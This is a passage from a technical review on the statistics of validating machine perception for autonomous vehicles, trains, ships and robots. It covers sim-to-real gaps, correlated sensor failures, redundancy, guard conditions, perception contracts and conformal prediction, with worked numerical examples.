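The numbers are small. If the modular system were equally likely to fail in both settings, four failures would all occur in the same setting about 8% of the time. For the end-to-end system's five failures on the difficult layout, the figure is below 1%. The layouts were deliberately hard, so the results do not estimate δ for ordinary driving, but they show that δ can be very large in the situations testers most want to simulate.

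### Real and synthetic images of the same scene

*Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026) compared three perception systems' outputs on 96 real street images from KITTI with their outputs on synthetic versions of the same scenes, made with ten image generators. The systems marked the drivable area, marked the lane lines and predicted a steering angle.

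The baseline generator had learned only to reproduce its target images. When it produced the synthetic images, the drivable areas found in the real and synthetic versions shared 38% of their combined area on average. On scales where 1 means full agreement, the steering outputs scored 0.36 and the lane lines 0.11. These figures give no reason to expect the verdicts to differ in only one case in a million. They are not failure rates, however, because two different drivable areas may both be safe to use.

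Images that looked more realistic did not reliably produce better results. The generator whose images differed most from their targets had the highest overlap in drivable area, at 58%, although the researchers regarded it as a failed model.

The researchers also examined which parts of an image each system relied on. For each image, they searched for a small change that would shift the system's output by a set amount, and mapped where the change fell. In 426 of 2,880 comparisons, the synthetic image ranked well on appearance and output agreement, but the maps for the two versions differed greatly. That count depends on how the researchers ranked the results, so it is not a general rate. On 60 further pairs from other scenes, output agreement was almost uncorrelated with the distance between maps (coefficients between −0.07 and −0.02).

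The bound on p_real requires only that the verdicts agree, but why they agree matters when testers extend the result to scenes they have not run in the real world. If a network recognises the road by its texture in real images but by the sky above it in synthetic ones, the outputs may agree in every matched scene and diverge when the sky changes.

### Simulating only what engineers can check

One reply to the limit is that a simulator does not have to get everything right, because engineers can measure perception on real images and simulate only planning and braking. Results from the model car support this. When the car used the true obstacle positions, the typical distance between its simulated and real paths fell from 1.37 metres to 0.25 metres.

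The vehicle model still needs checking. In separate tests, the simulated car's turning circle was 45% too small to the left and 14% too small to the right, possibly because its developers had calibrated it on right turns. But engineers can allow for errors like this. If they can show that a real car's stopping distance is never more than 10% longer than the simulated car's, a simulated stop from 50 km/h with 1.4 metres to spare will also succeed on the road. They can justify the 10% from mechanics and a modest number of brake tests, without three million matched runs.

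Images have no comparable margin, because a small change in the pixels can make a network miss a person. Euro NCAP, the European car safety rating programme, allows idealised perception in some of its virtual tests. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues caution that passing such tests does not show that perception is robust. Dividing the problem this way therefore works well for braking, but the perception failure rate still has to come from real data.

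### Replaying recorded drives

Testers can replay recorded drives instead of simulating the sensor signal. The detector being tested then receives the same glare, dirt and reflections as the detector in the original car. Replay is a strong alternative for testing detection and classification, provided that the new car has the same sensors.

Replaying a recorded drive works less well once the software's decisions change what happens next. If the new software brakes one second earlier than the recorded car did, at 7 metres per second squared, the car is 3.5 metres behind its recorded position when that second ends, so the next recorded images come from the wrong place. A pedestrian in the recording also behaves as she did in front of the recorded car. If she waited because that car kept its speed, she waits in the replay too, even though a braking car might have encouraged her to cross.

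Newer simulators reconstruct a scene from the recording and generate the images that the car would have captured from its new position. These images are synthetic, so it is again unclear how often the verdicts differ. Replay also does not reduce the number of real encounters needed for a first claim, since someone has to record them all.

### Finding failures without counting them

Simulation is easier to justify when engineers use it to look for failures. If the simulated car hits a pedestrian, they can stage the same encounter on a test track. A false alarm leads only to an unnecessary track test, and no safety claim depends on the simulator finding every failure. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) develops this idea by using results from a stand-in that is cheaper to test, and a limited number of tests on the target system, to predict which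 scenarios are worth testing next.

A search that relies on the simulator alone finds only failures that the simulator can reproduce. With the model car, such a search would have led engineers to investigate lane departures that the end-to-end system did not make in the real runs, and it would have missed the modular system's collisions. A search that finds nothing therefore provides little evidence about the failure rate. Once engineers confirm a failure, they can treat it as a known cause and measure its contribution, for example by importance sampling.

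### Many simulated runs and a few real ones

Statisticians can combine both kinds of run in one estimate. Let Fᵢ be the real result of encounter i and Gᵢ the simulated result of the same encounter, with 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. With n matched encounters and k further simulated results G′ⱼ, the estimate is

(1/k) Σⱼ G′ⱼ + (1/n) Σᵢ (Fᵢ − Gᵢ)

The first term is the simulated failure rate, and the second corrects it. Suppose the car fails in 2% of a large number of simulated runs, and 1,000 matched encounters contain 30 real failures and 20 simulated ones. The correction is then one percentage point, and the estimate is 3%. A biased simulator does not bias the estimate, as long as the matched encounters are a random sample from actual use.

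Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, also give the simulated results an adjustable weight. With the best weight, the variance of the estimate is

Var(F)/n × (1 − ρ² × k/(k + n))

where ρ is the correlation between the real and simulated results. Even with unlimited simulation, the variance cannot fall below 1 − ρ² times what the real runs alone would give.

Simulation can substantially reduce the number of real tests needed. For the average closest distance to another vehicle at intersections, 138 matched runs and 781 further simulated ones gave as precise an estimate as 807 real runs. The simulator reconstructed recorded drives, and the correlation was above 0.9. In another experiment, with a four-legged robot, the correlation was only 0.07 and simulation reduced the variance by less than 1%. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela,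 Snyder and colleagues, 2025) uses a related method that gives valid confidence intervals for any sample size. The method reduced the number of real trials needed for a robot arm by 20 to 25%, but the paper also describes a case in which the gap between simulation and reality was too large for simulation to help.

For rare failures, simulation reduces the number of real runs needed by much less than the number of simulated runs suggests. Suppose a detector fails in one real encounter in 10,000. The simulator reproduces nine in ten of these failures and raises as many false alarms as it misses failures. The correlation between simulated and real outcomes is then about 0.9. Since 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, testers need about a fifth as many real runs for the same precision. To need only a thousandth as many, they would need a simulator that misses no more than one real failure in 2,000.

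They would also have to know the correlation, and they can't estimate it until they have seen real failures. If 10,000 matched runs contain no failures of either kind, the estimated correction is zero, but the true one could be as high as three in 10,000 at 95% confidence. δ sets the same limit. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their method estimates averages and does not address rare, severe outcomes.

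### Risk Estimation Fidelity

Zhao and colleagues propose judging a simulator by whether it gives the right failure rate. They call this Risk Estimation Fidelity. If θ̂_r is the failure rate estimated from real scenarios and θ̂_s the rate estimated from simulated ones, the simulator meets the standard for a tolerance ε and an error probability α when

Pr(|θ̂_s − θ̂_r| < ε) > 1 − α

The estimates differ because of chance in the real sample, chance in the simulated sample and the simulator's bias. More runs reduce the effect of chance, but reducing the bias requires a better simulator.

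In the example, a "failure" is a near miss, ε is two percentage points and α is 5%. The car has 17 near misses in 500 real scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). The probability that the difference is within the tolerance is 83%, below the required 95%. Running 4,000 simulated scenarios raises it only to 91%. The testers then improve the simulator and get 58 near misses in 2,000 scenarios. The simulator now passes, with a probability just over 95%. They then simulate 50,000 scenarios and get a near-miss rate of 2.83%, with a 95% interval from 2.69% to 2.98%.

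That narrow interval applies to the rate in the simulator. The rate measured on the road, 3.4%, lies outside it. If the testers allow for a difference of two percentage points between the simulator and the road, the interval widens to 0.7% to 5.0%. The 500 real scenarios alone give 1.8% to 5.0%, so the 50,000 simulated ones have not narrowed the range for the real rate.

Adjusting the simulator until it passes creates another problem, because the testers compare it with the same 500 real scenarios each time. If that sample happened to contain unusually few near misses, they may tune the simulator to produce too few as well. Zhao and colleagues recommend checking the simulator again as more real data arrive.

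A detector can also fail at similar rates on the road and in a simulator, but on different cases. Suppose it misses 3% of pedestrians on the road because of glare, and 3% in the simulator because of badly drawn shadows. If the two groups do not overlap, δ is about 6%. The simulator would give the correct overall rate in that one setting without reproducing any of the individual failures. If the company moved the detector to a cloudier city, the real rate might fall while the simulated one stayed the same.

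Rare failures are the most serious difficulty. If the true rate is one in 10,000, a sample of 500 real scenarios has a 95% chance of containing no failure. A simulator in which the detector never fails would then match the real sample exactly. Zhao and colleagues point this out, and add that their calculation relies on a normal approximation that breaks down when failures are rare. They want to use a Bayesian calculation to combine test results with evidence about the quality of the simulator's physical models, but leave that to future work.

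## From misperceptions to dangerous decisions

A vehicle can meet a safety target even if its perception fails far more often than the target allows, because a misperception leads to an accident only if the vehicle then acts dangerously and nothing else prevents the collision. Fränzle and Hein call such a system "safer than perception". The software has to keep errors in single images, map cells or sensors from turning into wrong decisions. It can do this if the errors are scattered, but not if one cause, such as glare, produces many of them together.

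### Errors that do no harm

*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) models how often overlooked hazards turn into accidents. The modelled car has to brake for hazards such as a slowing vehicle ahead, and it detects each one in time, detects it late or overlooks it. An overlooked hazard may end in a collision or resolve itself, for instance if the vehicle ahead speeds up again. On open road at more than 15 metres per second, an overlooked hazard lasts 0.8 seconds on average in the model before the car crashes or detects it late. Some accidents happen despite correct detection, as when another driver cuts in too closely.

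Popov and colleagues say that an automated car must have fewer than one accident in 100,000 hours to match the average German driver. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the car has to brake for 20 hazards an hour and that one overlooked hazard in 100 ends in a collision. The car must then overlook fewer than one hazard in 20,000. If every overlooked hazard ended in a collision, the limit would be one in two million.

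However, the share that ends in a collision may not stay at one in 100. Fog that hides a stopped car from the software also hides it from other drivers, who might otherwise have made room, and a wet road lengthens the braking distance. The share may therefore be highest in the conditions where the software overlooks the most.

Vehicles can also tolerate small errors in position if they keep a generous distance. Løvoll, Karolius and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Collision Avoidance Robustness to Establish Situational Awareness Requirements*, measured this for a simulated ship. They added random errors to the position of another ship that the collision-avoidance software received, and ran each encounter 1,000 times at each error level. When the other ship crossed ahead, the average closest distance fell from 358 metres without errors to about 330 metres once the errors had a standard deviation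 of 8 metres or more. When the ships met head-on, it fell from 374 to about 365 metres, and only after the standard deviation passed 15 metres.

The ship also changed course more often as the errors grew, although the international collision regulations call for few and obvious manoeuvres. Even without errors, it made about seven turns of more than 10 degrees in the crossing encounter and three in the head-on one. Løvoll and colleagues think this reflects a weakness of the algorithm.

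Results like these let engineers work backwards from an acceptable distance to the accuracy that situation awareness needs. They do not give a collision rate, because that depends on the rare runs in which the ships come much closer than average. Even 1,000 runs without a collision would support an upper bound on that rate no lower than about three in 1,000. The study also covers only two encounters, in calm open water, and the researchers did not base the errors on measurements from real sensors.

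The errors in the study were random, so they partly cancel when the ship's tracking software smooths its measurements. If 100 independent errors each have a standard deviation of 20 metres, their average has a standard deviation of 2 metres. But if a misaligned radar places the other ship 20 metres too far away every time, averaging does not reduce the error.

### Twelve images of one sign

Pai's aircraft system, which warns pilots of no-entry signs, checks 12 images of each sign and confirms the sign if the network finds it in at least six. The system may miss at most 2 × 10⁻⁴ signs per taxi operation, or one in 5,000. This target comes from aviation rules that allow a failure with minor consequences once in 1,000 flight hours. An earlier safety analysis allotted 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight to missed signs, and halved it because a flight passes two signs on average. A missed sign counts as minor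 because the pilot is also looking for signs, although a low sun that hides a sign from the camera may hide it from the pilot too.

If the images are independent, the system meets this target when the network misses the sign in at most about 12.4% of images. Pai sets the network's limit at 10%, which gives about 5 × 10⁻⁵ missed signs per taxi operation, a quarter of the target.

Now suppose that glare blanks all 12 images in one approach in 1,000. The probability of missing the sign is then

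0.001 + 0.999 × 0.00005 ≈ 0.00105

which is five times the target and about 20 times the calculated figure. The miss rate per image rises only from 10% to 10.1%, so testers who score single images would hardly notice.

The aircraft taxis at up to 15.4 metres per second, and the system must be able to detect a sign from 85 metres away. The pilot's reaction takes 3 seconds, or 46 metres, and braking takes another 20 metres. That leaves 19 metres for detection, so all 12 images are taken within about 1.2 seconds, and glare could easily last that long.

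A miss rate of 10% per image does not determine how many signs the system misses. On average, the network misses 1.2 of the 12 images in an approach. The system confirms every sign if the network never misses more than six images in one approach, but it fails in 1.2/7, or 17%, of approaches if the misses always come in groups of seven.

Pai assumes independence only to set requirements. He argues that random errors lie between the best case, a network that is always right, and the worst, one that is always wrong, and concludes that any network that meets the requirements will also meet the target. This does not follow from the requirement on single images, because a network that misses 10% of images in groups can be much worse than one that misses them at random. But Pai also keeps the target for complete signs as a requirement, and wants engineers to verify it with realistic, correlated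 image sequences. If they do, they may still design an inadequate network because they wrongly assumed independence, but they will not certify it.

Verifying the target in this way takes about 15,000 independent approaches without a missed sign, at 95% confidence. To rely on the calculation instead, engineers would have to show that blackouts of all 12 images are rare enough. Ordinary misses already account for 5 × 10⁻⁵ of the target, so blackouts may occur in at most 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ of approaches. Showing this takes about 20,000 approaches without a blackout, so in this example testing the complete system takes fewer approaches.

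### Guard conditions

Fränzle and Hein apply similar reasoning to an assumed occupancy grid, a map that divides the area around the car into cells and records what the software has detected in each. A guard condition is a logical condition on these cells that must hold before the car starts a risky manoeuvre. For example, before driving around an obstacle through the oncoming lane, the car must find that its own lane is blocked, so the manoeuvre is necessary, and that the relevant part of the oncoming lane is empty, so the manoeuvre is safe.

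In their example, the second condition combines 635 checks for pedestrians, cars and motorcycles in different cells. If each check wrongly reported an object 1% of the time, independently of the others, the car would recognise an empty lane as empty only about twice in 1,000 attempts. Conditions that require every cell to be right therefore need some tolerance for errors.

To show how to add it, Fränzle and Hein consider a patch of 15 cells in front of the car. The software finds an object in an occupied cell with probability 0.85 and wrongly reports one in an empty cell with probability 0.2. Under the original condition, the patch counts as blocked if at least one cell appears occupied. But every flat obstacle large enough to matter covers six cells, and the car can straddle smaller ones or pass them within its lane. Requiring at least six occupied cells instead of one would therefore never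 change the answer if perception were perfect, but it makes a large difference when perception is imperfect.

A false positive occurs when the condition appears to hold but does not. Here it means that the software reports an obstacle when the patch is empty. The paper's formal definition reverses this, but its calculations use the usual meaning.

| Occupied cells required | False alarms, independent cells | Detection of one obstacle, independent cells | False alarms if all cells err together |
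|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.5% | over 99.9% | 20% |
| 3 | 60.2% | 99.9% | 20% |
| 4 | 35.2% | 99.2% | 20% |
| 5 | 16.4% | 95.4% | 20% |
| 6 | 6.1% | 83.4% | 20% |

Requiring six cells reduces false alarms to about a sixteenth, and the software still detects an obstacle about as reliably as it detects an object in a single cell. Both results depend on the cells failing independently. If a reflection from a wet road makes either all 15 cells appear occupied or none of them, the software raises a false alarm 20% of the time, however many cells are required.

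Fränzle and Hein expect the benefit to grow exponentially on a finer grid. Suppose engineers divide each cell into four, giving 60 cells, and an obstacle covers 24 of them. If the smaller cells err independently at the same rates, requiring 24 of them cuts false alarms to about 0.03% and raises detection to about 92%. But the four parts of an old cell show neighbouring pieces of the same reflection. If they always err together, false alarms stay at 6.1%, because the finer grid adds no new evidence.

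For the oncoming lane, the dangerous error is missing a vehicle, so engineers want a low detection threshold there, even though it causes more needless waiting. If a vehicle covers six cells and the software misses each one independently with probability 0.15, it misses all six about once in 88,000 encounters. But if glare hides the whole vehicle once in 1,000 encounters, no threshold can bring the rate of missed vehicles below one in 1,000.

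Fränzle and Hein acknowledge that errors in neighbouring cells are likely to depend on one another, and they leave analysing this to future work. They expect similar effects when errors are dependent, partly because real obstacles are connected, which gives the software further clues. They build on a 2023 paper by Fränzle and other colleagues, which proves bounds on how often a guard condition gives the wrong answer. The proof allows each cell's error rate to vary within known limits, but it relies on an "Independent Labelling Assumption" that, given the true contents of all the cells, an error in one cell does not change the probability of errors in the others. Glare violates this assumption because it affects many cells and is not part of their contents.

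Fränzle and Hein (2024) also show how a computer could find the best version of a condition. The computer lists the combinations of cell contents that cannot occur in reality and chooses, for each one, whether the condition should count as true. It uses integer linear programming, a standard optimisation method, to make the choices that detect the most real cases while keeping false positives below a set limit. Direct calculation becomes impractical beyond about 20 cells, so Fränzle and Hein propose grouping symmetrical cases. The method needs the probability of each combination of errors as an input. Engineers could enter probabilities that include common causes, if they knew them.

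### Separately developed programs

Engineers often protect a system by giving the same task to several components. This has worked well for mechanical and electrical parts. Butler and Finelli consider it reasonable to assume that computers fail independently if they have separate housings and power supplies and enough shielding. They doubt that this assumption holds for design faults, which come from human reasoning.

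Suppose that three teams write programs for the same task and the system follows the majority. It fails if at least two programs fail on the same input. If each fails with probability p and they are independent, this probability is

3p² − 2p³ ≈ 3p²

If the programs fail independently, each with a probability p of one in a million per input, the system fails on about three inputs in a trillion. At one input per second, that is about 10⁻⁸ failures per hour. To support the one-in-a-million figure, testers would need to run each program for only 35 days, or three million inputs, without a failure. If the programs are not independent, Butler and Finelli put the system's failure rate anywhere between zero and about one in 100 per hour.

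In the 1980s, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 versions of a program written separately and ran each on a million inputs. Butler and Finelli report that the versions failed on 0.07% of inputs on average. Two independent versions with this failure rate would fail together about once in two million inputs. Joint failures were so much more common than expected under independence that Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption with 99% confidence. Other researchers later confirmed the result.

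Programs can fail together even if their authors never meet, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose that one input in 1,000 is hard, and that each version has a 70% chance of failing on a hard input and never fails on an easy one. Each version then fails on 0.07% of all inputs. On any hard input, two versions fail independently of each other, so both fail 49% of the time. Over all inputs, both fail with probability

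0.001 × 0.7² = 0.00049

which is 1,000 times the 0.0007² that independence predicts. Two neural networks could easily behave in the same way. Even if engineers train them on different images, both may find a person in a dark coat at dusk hard to see.

Testing can reveal common shared failures but not very rare ones. Butler and Finelli describe programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the programs failed independently, two would fail together about once in ten billion hours. Suppose they actually fail together once in ten million hours. Testers who ran them for 100 years would see about nine failures of each program and have a 92% chance of seeing no joint failure. They might conclude that the programs fail independently, although the system fails about 1,000 times as often as that assumption implies.

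Redundancy can still reduce failures, even though nobody can demonstrate extremely low failure rates by assuming independence. In the example with hard inputs, a single version fails on 0.07% of inputs and both versions fail together on 0.049%, so a system that needs only one correct answer fails 30% less often than a single version. With less similar programs, the improvement could be much larger.

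### A train with six detectors

Gleirscher and colleagues argue that redundancy can let a driverless freight train detect obstacles reliably enough with cameras alone. Each of three modules has two channels, one with a neural network and one with conventional image processing. A module reports an obstacle if either channel does, and the train brakes unless all three modules report a clear track. The system therefore misses an obstacle only if all six channels do.

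If each channel misses 4% of obstacles, the calculation is short:

- Both channels in one module miss the obstacle: 0.04² = 0.0016
- All three modules miss it: 0.0016³ ≈ 4.1 × 10⁻⁹
- With two encounters in 24 hours, the hazard rate is 4.1 × 10⁻⁹ × 2/24 ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour

This is about 300 times below the target of 10⁻⁷ per hour. Peleska and colleagues later repeated the claim and concluded that such trains can be certified today, though they consider driverless high-speed passenger trains on open track infeasible for now.

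The result depends on these assumptions:

- The channels miss no more than 4% of obstacles. Gleirscher and colleagues assume this figure as an example. The published results they cite suggest only that neither kind of channel currently gets below 2%.
- The train meets an obstacle, or conditions too poor to see one, twice a day.
- The six channels miss obstacles independently.
- In fog, snow or a sandstorm, at least one channel recognises that its images are unusable, and the train stops.
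- Strict development has removed all dangerous design faults from the hardware and the conventional software.
- The train travels at no more than 120 km/h, because nobody has published reliable failure rates for faster trains.
- A target of 10⁻⁷ per hour is strict enough, because a freight train endangers fewer people than a passenger train.

Gleirscher and colleagues also note that the European railway standard for safety-related electronics allows this kind of redundancy argument only for random hardware faults.

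Independence is by far the most important assumption. Suppose all six channels miss one obstacle in 1,000, perhaps a boulder the colour of the track bed. The hazard rate is then about 8.3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, more than 800 times the target, even though each channel's miss rate rises only from 4% to 4.1%. The six channels together still miss about 40 times fewer obstacles than one channel alone, but they fall far short of the claimed figure.

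Moderately bad weather could also defeat the calculation, even if no obstacle is invisible to all six. Suppose that each channel misses 2% of obstacles in good conditions and 22% in the tenth of encounters that happen in drizzle or against a low sun. Its average miss rate is still 4%. If the channels are independent within each kind of weather, all six miss an obstacle with probability

0.9 × 0.02⁶ + 0.1 × 0.22⁶ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

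The hazard rate is then about 9 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, nine times the target and nearly 3,000 times the calculated rate. Almost all the risk comes from the bad weather. The fault detection in the fourth assumption may not help, because it is designed to catch images that show no shapes or only noise, and images taken in drizzle may look normal.

Engineers could calculate the hazard rate separately for each kind of weather and stop the train when the rate gets too high, which would deal with the causes they know about. For unknown causes, they would have to show that at most one obstacle in 833,000 escapes all six channels, the target's limit. This takes about 2.5 million encounters without such a miss. At two encounters a day, a single train would need 3,400 years, and a fleet of 1,000 trains would need nearly three and a half years.

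### Measuring how often errors coincide

Gleirscher and colleagues propose a statistical test to show that the two channels in a module are independent. An algorithm finds the pixels that each channel relied on for its answer, and a chi-squared test checks whether the two sets of pixels are related. If they are, the engineers retrain the network or change its structure.

This test does not measure joint failures directly. Two good detectors should both rely on the pixels that show the boulder, so their maps may be related because both work well. Conversely, the maps may be unrelated because one channel uses the boulder's outline and the other its surface, yet both channels may miss the boulder in poor light.

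A more direct test is to show both channels the same obstacles and count how often both miss one. In 10,000 independent encounters, independent channels that each miss 4% of obstacles would both miss about 16. If one obstacle in 1,000 were invisible to both, they would both miss about 26. At the usual 5% significance level, a test of this size would detect the difference about two times in three. But if none of the 10,000 obstacles was missed by all six channels, testers could conclude only that all six miss at most three in 10,000, which is 250 times what the train's target allows.

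Berk, Schubert and colleagues (2018), in *Absicherung der Umfeldwahrnehmung von hoch- und vollautomatisierten Fahrzeugen*, include dependence in the calculation itself. The researchers, from the Technical University of Munich and Audi, consider a car that accepts an object if at least two of its three sensors detect it. They describe shared errors with a correlation ρ. When errors are rare, ρ is approximately the probability that a second sensor fails when the first does. In their model, if each sensor fails with a small probability p and ρ is also small, at least two fail together with probability of about

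3p² + 3pρ

The second term is larger than the first as soon as ρ exceeds p, so for very reliable sensors even a tiny correlation matters.

In Berk and colleagues' example, the car is allowed to miss an object at most once in a billion hours, and each error lasts half a second. If the sensors are independent, each is allowed to fail about 1.5 × 10⁻³ times per hour. They point out that testers can check this in about a thousand hours, whereas checking the whole system would take billions. The next table shows what their full model gives for other correlations, along with the failure-free hours each sensor would need for 95% confidence.

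| Correlation ρ | Allowed failures per sensor and hour | Failure-free hours per sensor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 × 10⁻³ | 1,900 |
| 0.0001 | 3.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 900,000 |
| 0.01 | 3.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 89 million |
| 1 | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion |

Berk and colleagues expect the errors of radar, cameras and lidar to be only weakly dependent, because these sensors work on different physical principles. They say this would still make the requirement for each sensor much easier to meet. Weak dependence would help, since with a correlation of 1%, each sensor may fail 34 times as often as it could if all three always failed together. But the requirement is still about 46,000 times as strict as it would be with independent sensors, and it is no longer practical to test.

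Engineers can estimate ρ by counting how often one sensor misses an object that another sensor also missed. If the radar missed 300 objects and the lidar detected all of them, ρ for that pair would be at most about 1%, at 95% confidence. However, a sensor that just meets the requirement in the first row fails once in about 650 hours, so collecting 300 misses would take 190,000 hours. Testers could collect misses faster in heavy rain, but the correlation may be different on a dry day.

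Berk and colleagues also developed a way to estimate sensor error rates from a fleet's data without ground truth. The method gives correct results only if its model of the dependence between sensors is adequate, so engineers cannot use it to find out whether the sensors are independent. Berk and colleagues list the dependence between different sensor technologies as a subject for further research, and note that their model cannot represent some extreme forms of dependence.

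A newer proposal treats the worst shared errors separately instead of describing them with a correlation. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that uses a vision-language model, an AI system that interprets images and text, to recognise hazards such as the area around a wet-floor sign. The robot observes each hazard several times as it approaches. These observations are not independent, because if the model misses the hazard in one image, it is likely to miss it in the next.

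The researchers accept a 10% chance that the robot enters an unsafe area during a trip, and they divide this risk into two parts. A third of it, or 3.3 percentage points, covers situations in which the model cannot recognise the hazard however many observations it receives. The other 6.7 points cover ordinary misses, for which they use a deliberately low detection probability to allow for the remaining correlation between misses. If their assumptions about detection hold, this guarantees that at least 90% of trips are safe.

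This handles common causes better than multiplying miss rates, because the share for hopeless situations does not shrink as the robot takes more images. But the researchers chose the 3.3% rather than measuring it. In simulation, the robot avoided the hazard in 28 of 30 unsafe tasks (93%), which they regard as confirming the guarantee. Even if all 30 trials were independent, two failures would support an upper bound of about 20% on the failure rate. The trials were six tasks repeated five times each, so one hazard that the model could not recognise might account for several failures.

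At this level of risk, engineers could directly measure the share of situations in which the model cannot recognise the hazard. To show at 95% confidence that this share is at most 3.3%, they would need to test the model in about 90 independently chosen situations, with the model succeeding in all of them. To show that it is at most one in 833,000, as the freight train requires, they would again need about 2.5 million.

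## Guarantees that depend on a bound on perception error

Fränzle and Hein's guard conditions let a car act safely even if some cells of its map are wrong. A related approach lets it act safely even if its measurements are somewhat inaccurate. Engineers use data to show that the perception error rarely exceeds a limit, such as two metres, and then prove that the car is safe while the error stays within that limit. The proof requires a model of the car's brakes and steering, which engineers have, but not a model of how the neural network works.

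In November 2023, three years after Fränzle asked his question, SafeTRANS (2023) held a workshop on "Bounding the Uncertainty of Perception" as a basis for type certification. Martin Portier of Germany's maritime agency, which would have to approve such systems for ships, wrote in his abstract that adequate tools for assessing the quality of AI systems did not yet exist.

An early guarantee of this form, *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* (2019), bounds the error only near the training data. It assumes that the error changes slowly as the vehicle moves. If the error is 0.5 metres at one training position and changes by at most 0.2 metres per metre travelled, it is at most 1.1 metres anywhere within three metres of that position. But a detector that suddenly loses a pedestrian in front of a bright screen violates the assumption.

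### Perception contracts

A perception contract specifies which outputs the perception software may give for each true state of the world. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) defines it by two conditions. Conformance means that the software's outputs always stay within the contract in the surroundings it covers. Correctness means that the vehicle stays safe whichever permitted output it receives.

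Suppose a car travels at 50 km/h towards a pedestrian standing in its lane. It estimates her distance ten times a second, and as soon as an estimate is 18 metres or less, it brakes fully until it stops. The car covers 1.4 metres between estimates and needs 13.8 metres to stop. The contract permits any estimate that exceeds the true distance by at most two metres.

In the worst case, she is just over 16 metres away, the estimate is just over 18 metres and the car does not brake. At the next estimate she is 14.6 metres away. The estimate can now be at most 16.6 metres, so the car brakes and stops 0.8 metres short of her. The same argument works for any overestimate e that satisfies

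18 − e − 1.4 ≥ 13.8

or e ≤ 2.8 metres. Underestimates only make the car brake early. The proof holds whether glare, rain or an unknown cause produced the error. If the detector does not report her at all, the error is unlimited, which violates the contract.

*Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (2021) starts from a proof that the vehicle would be safe with perfect perception, and looks for a contract on the network's outputs between two extremes. At one extreme, the contract permits only the network's exact outputs and is as hard to analyse as the network itself. At the other, it permits every output, so it always holds but can't be used to prove the vehicle safe.

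The proof settles correctness, but conformance still depends on data. Nobody can prove that a network never overestimates a distance by more than 2.8 metres on real streets, so engineers have to estimate how often it does:

Pr(collision) ≤ Pr(overestimate exceeds 2.8 metres at some point in the encounter)

By the zero-failure formula, they need 2,995 independent encounters without such an overestimate to bound this probability at one in 1,000, with 95% confidence.

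Miao and colleagues also use contracts while the car is driving. The car does not know the true distance, so their software works out which true states could have produced the current estimate and acts on the riskiest of them. In the braking example, an estimate of 19 metres could mean that the pedestrian is only 17 metres away, so the car would act as if the pedestrian were 17 metres away. They tested this in simulated cruise control on 45 scenarios in which the original perception software had led to safety violations. The correction prevented violations in 33 scenarios, and the corrected runs took only 2.8% longer on average. The researchers suggest that the other 12 may have failed because the contract they had learned from data did not cover all the perception software's errors.

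In *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023) learned a similar set of possible true values for a quadcopter's vision system. The quadcopter used this set to land safely on its pad despite perception errors, and it failed at the same task without the set.

### Split conformal prediction

Engineers can fix the limit at 2.8 metres in advance and count how often the error exceeds it. With conformal prediction, they instead choose how often the error may exceed the limit, and calculate the limit from data. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the most widely used version, split conformal prediction. For the pedestrian's distance, the steps are:

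1. Train the detector and then leave it unchanged.
2. Collect n new encounters, called the calibration set, and give each a score. Here the score is the largest overestimate during the encounter.
3. Choose an error level α and sort the scores from smallest to largest. The limit q is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. In each new encounter, assume that no estimate exceeds the true distance by more than q.

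With 999 encounters and an error level of 1%, q is the 990th score, which is the tenth largest. Suppose q is 1.8 metres. A new encounter exceeds q only if its score is among the ten largest of all 1,000. If the new encounter is equally likely to take any place in the order, the probability that it exceeds q is at most 1%. Since 1.8 metres is less than 2.8, the car stops in time in at least 99% of encounters.

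This reasoning requires the encounters to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. Independent encounters from the same operational profile are exchangeable. Encounters that all share an unknown camera misalignment are also exchangeable, although their errors are not independent. Calibration encounters from summer and new ones from winter are not exchangeable if the detector performs differently in winter.

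The method makes no assumption about how good the detector is. A poor detector gets a larger limit, and if it misses ten of the 999 pedestrians completely, the limit is infinite. Conformal prediction also works for labels. If the set of plausible labels for an object is "pedestrian" and "waste bin", the car has to be safe in both cases.

The 1% is an average over all the calibration sets that the engineers might have collected. With their set of 999 independent encounters, there is about a 5% chance that the error will exceed the limit in more than 1.6% of future encounters. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) shows how to correct for this by choosing a stricter error level. The engineers would use the fifth-largest score instead of the tenth-largest, and could then be 95% confident that future errors exceed the limit in at most 1% of encounters.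 This stronger claim requires the encounters to be independent, not just exchangeable. If the engineers use the largest score as the limit, the calculation becomes the zero-failure formula.

Developers also have to avoid using the calibration data to make design choices. If they calibrate two detectors on the same encounters and keep the one with the smaller errors, the original guarantee no longer applies.

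### What 99% coverage leaves open

Coverage is the share of cases in which the true value lies within the limit. Suppose snow affects 1% of encounters, and the limit holds in every encounter except those. Coverage is then 99%, as promised, although the car has no protection in snow.

Engineers can calibrate separately for snow. At an error level of 1%, they need at least 99 encounters in snow to get a finite limit, or about 9,900 in total if they sample at random from actual use. They can do this only for conditions they have listed. Angelopoulos and Bates note that no method can guarantee useful coverage for every possible input without further assumptions.

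Very low error levels need very large calibration sets. The position in step 3 must not lie beyond the end of the list, which requires

n ≥ 1/α − 1

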